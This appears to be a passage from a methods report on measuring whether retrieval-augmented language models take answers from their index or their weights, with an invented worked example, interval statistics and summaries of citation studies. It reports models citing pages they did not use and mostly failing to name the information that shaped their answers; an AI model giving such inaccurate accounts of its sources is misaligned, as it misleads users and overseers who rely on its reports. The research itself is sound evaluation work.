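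### A worked example with invented numbers

This hypothetical test uses 1,000 facts from a company's text index, each about a different subject. The model knows 400 of the facts and doesn't know another 400, and the remaining 200 are about made-up subjects. The tester removes all other pages that contain the original answers and gives each entry one new value. Two more runs with other plausible values give similar results.

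The changed entry reaches the model for 900 facts. For those, the answers are as follows.

| Kind of fact | Entry reached the model | New answer | Old answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 360 of 400 | 288 | 54 | 18 |
| Unknown | 360 of 400 | 342 | 2 | 16 |
| Invented | 180 of 200 | 173 | 0 | 7 |
| All | 900 of 1,000 | 803 | 56 | 41 |

The system follows the store for 803 of the 900 facts, so the following rate is 89.2%. With the entries deleted, it gives the "new" value for 18 of the same 900 facts, so $B$ is 2.0% and the corrected rate is 87.2 percentage points. The reversion rate is 56/900, or 6.2%.

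The model overrides 54 of the 360 changed entries about known facts, or 15.0%, but only 0.6% of those about unknown facts. The overall rate therefore depends on the share of known facts the tester chose. If a tenth of the company's real questions concerned known facts, the expected override rate would be $0.1 \times 15.0\% + 0.9 \times 0.6\%$, or about 2%.

The model gives the old answer for 36 of the 40 known facts whose entry never reached it. Without the trace, the tester would have added these 36 to the 54 and reported that the model overrode 22.5% of entries about known facts.

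Then the tester deletes all the facts and counts how often the original answers survive.

| Kind of fact | Lookups on | Lookups off |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 388 of 400 | 384 of 400 |
| Unknown | 26 of 400 | 12 of 400 |
| Invented | 9 of 200 | 4 of 200 |

With lookups off, the model guesses 2.0% of the invented facts correctly, so $G$ is 2.0%. Leakage for the unknown facts is 3.0% before correction and 1.0 percentage point after, which could easily be chance. But twice as many of these answers survive with lookups on, so the tester should check the traces for entries that the deletion missed.

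Leakage for the known facts is 96.0%, or 94.0 points after correction. This is expected, since the tester chose facts the model could answer without the index. Still, the same model followed 80.0% of the changed entries about such facts. The company could use its index to correct most of these answers, but not to erase them. By this report's definition, the store governs most of the answers about unknown and invented facts, but not those about known ones.

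When the tester changes an unrelated entry instead, 11 of the 1,000 answers change, so random disturbance explains very little. Of the 288 known facts on which the model followed the new entry, 150 have a usable two-step question. The answer to that question matches the new fact in 105 cases (70%) and the old fact in 27. The system often applies the new fact, but less reliably than it repeats the fact.

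### How certain the rates are

The override rate of 15.0% comes from only 360 facts. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a measured proportion $\hat{p}$ from $n$ independent cases, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Here it gives 11.7% to 19.1%.

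A test that finds no leaks only puts an upper bound on the leakage rate. If each fact has a probability $p$ of leaking, the probability of seeing no leaks in 1,000 independent cases is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/1000$, so the rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A database with 54.6 million entries could still have more than 160,000 leaks at that rate. The bound also assumes that the scoring catches every leak. If strict matching misses half of them, the bound doubles to about 0.6%.

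Asking about 200 facts in five wordings each also produces 1,000 answers, but much less information. If the weights hold a fact, the model will probably reveal it under several wordings, and if they don't, it will probably fail under all of them. For $k$ facts with $m$ wordings each, a rough correction is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between answers about the same fact. If the wordings always succeed or fail together, $\rho$ is 1, the test has only 200 independent cases, and the bound rises to 1.5%. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.9%. More wordings are still useful for finding leaks that one question would miss, but they can't replace more facts.

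A tester can handle this with a program that draws whole facts at random, with replacement and with all their wordings and conditions, then recalculates the rates, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, resampled whole questions in the same way, because one question could produce up to seven cited claims from the same passages. This also works for $F - B$, as long as each draw keeps both runs for the same fact together. It doesn't help when the original sample has no leaks, because every redrawn sample will also have none.

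### Why a correct citation is not enough

Checking citations looks easier but doesn't reliably show where answers came from, because some systems write the answer first and then search for a page to support it. Such a system can cite a suitable page every time without having used it to write the answer. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design.

Other systems write the citations along with the answer. Wallat and colleagues showed that Command R+ often moved its citation to a document after they pasted a few words from its answer into that document, but they didn't measure how often it would have cited the document anyway. Khan and Bhuyan added this control in a test of Qwen2.5 7B. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. When they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon,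 the model cited that summary.

Adding four words to an uncited passage moved the citation 9.1 to 14.8% of the time on three sets of questions answered from Wikipedia, and 2.9% of the time on web text. The control rate is zero in this version because removing the words restores the original prompt and the original citation.

Another version shows why the control matters. Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited those passages somewhere in its new answer 79 to 90% of the time, but this isn't evidence that planting worked, because the model cited them 100% of the time with nothing planted. When they counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, planting did have an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 points.

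They also acknowledge that a citation might move for another reason. Once the passage contains the words, a model told to answer only from the passages might cite it because it is following that instruction.

A more direct test is to change the answer itself. Abbas and colleagues altered it in every passage and tested six models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Across the models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of answers still gave the original value. In the four larger models, 89 to 100% of these answers included a citation, about the same rate as for answers that followed the passages. A citation is therefore almost no evidence of whether the model used the source.

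Abbas and colleagues also tested programs that judge whether a passage supports a claim, and found them no better than chance at identifying answers that came from memory. They attribute this to the nature of such checks, since a model can cite a passage that agrees with what it remembers. That argument is right for ordinary use, but their experiment doesn't quite show it. They had removed the remembered value from every passage, so a competent checker should have detected that the cited passage gave a different one. Part of the problem was therefore weak checkers. A perfect checker would have done well on the altered passages, but it still couldn't tell whether an answer came from the passage or the weights when the two agree.

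A citation list can also leave out passages that mattered. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes an answer that cited exactly the two sources the benchmark listed as correct. When the researchers removed the ten retrieved documents one at a time, removing one of the cited documents had little effect, but removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or its citations. This is a single example, and removing an irrelevant page can also change a model's output, so the result doesn't prove that the model took facts from all seven.

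### Testing a system from outside

A tester who can only type questions into an assistant can still run some of these experiments. If the assistant accepts documents, the tester can supply one, ask about a value in it, then change the value and ask again in a new conversation. This shows how the assistant treats text that certainly reaches it, but it may treat pages from its own index differently.

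Removing a piece of information also needs only prompts. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave models a question along with a suggested answer, then asked the same question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer the first time and at most once in the four later tries. This measures whether the answer depends on the suggestion, so if the model would have given the same answer anyway, the suggestion counts as having no influence, even if the model did read the answer from it.

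Asking the assistant what it relied on is much less useful. Zhou and colleagues told eleven leading models to end each answer by naming the information it depended on. When a suggestion had influenced the answer, nine models mentioned it only 1 to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini did so 71% of the time, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Training on the results of the removal test made four smaller open models considerably more accurate, so the problem may be fixable. But a tester can't assume a commercial assistant has had such training.

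For a system that searches the web, the tester can publish a page containing an invented fact that exists nowhere else. If the system repeats the fact before a new model could have trained on it, the answer must have come from the page or a copy of it. This shows that the search can supply an answer, but not what happens when the weights hold a different one. To test that, the tester can wait for a real change, such as a new museum director, and ask who the director is before and after the museum updates its website. The comparison fails if the operator replaces the model between the two questions.

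Access to the model's probabilities helps only a little. The best method that Abbas and colleagues tried compares the model's probabilities at the disputed word with and without the passages. On average, it ranked an answer from the weights as more suspicious than one from the passages 79% of the time. For Qwen2.5 7B, this fell to 65% when they considered only facts already stored in the weights. The method mostly detects whether a fact is stored in the weights, but the tester needs to find out whether the answer came from there.

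Someone testing a system from outside mainly lacks the retrieval trace, the record of what the system retrieved. Links in an answer are a poor substitute, because commercial systems may write web addresses from their weights without having opened the pages, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

A tester who can get entries changed but can't see the trace can still set limits on how often the model follows or overrides them. In the invented example, this tester would find that the system gave the new answer for at least 288 of the 400 known facts and the old one for 90. If luck played no part, the model follows at least 72% of the entries it receives, and overrides account for at most 22.5% of all answers about known facts. Without the operator's log, the tester couldn't tell how many of the 90 old answers were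 overrides and how many were failed searches.
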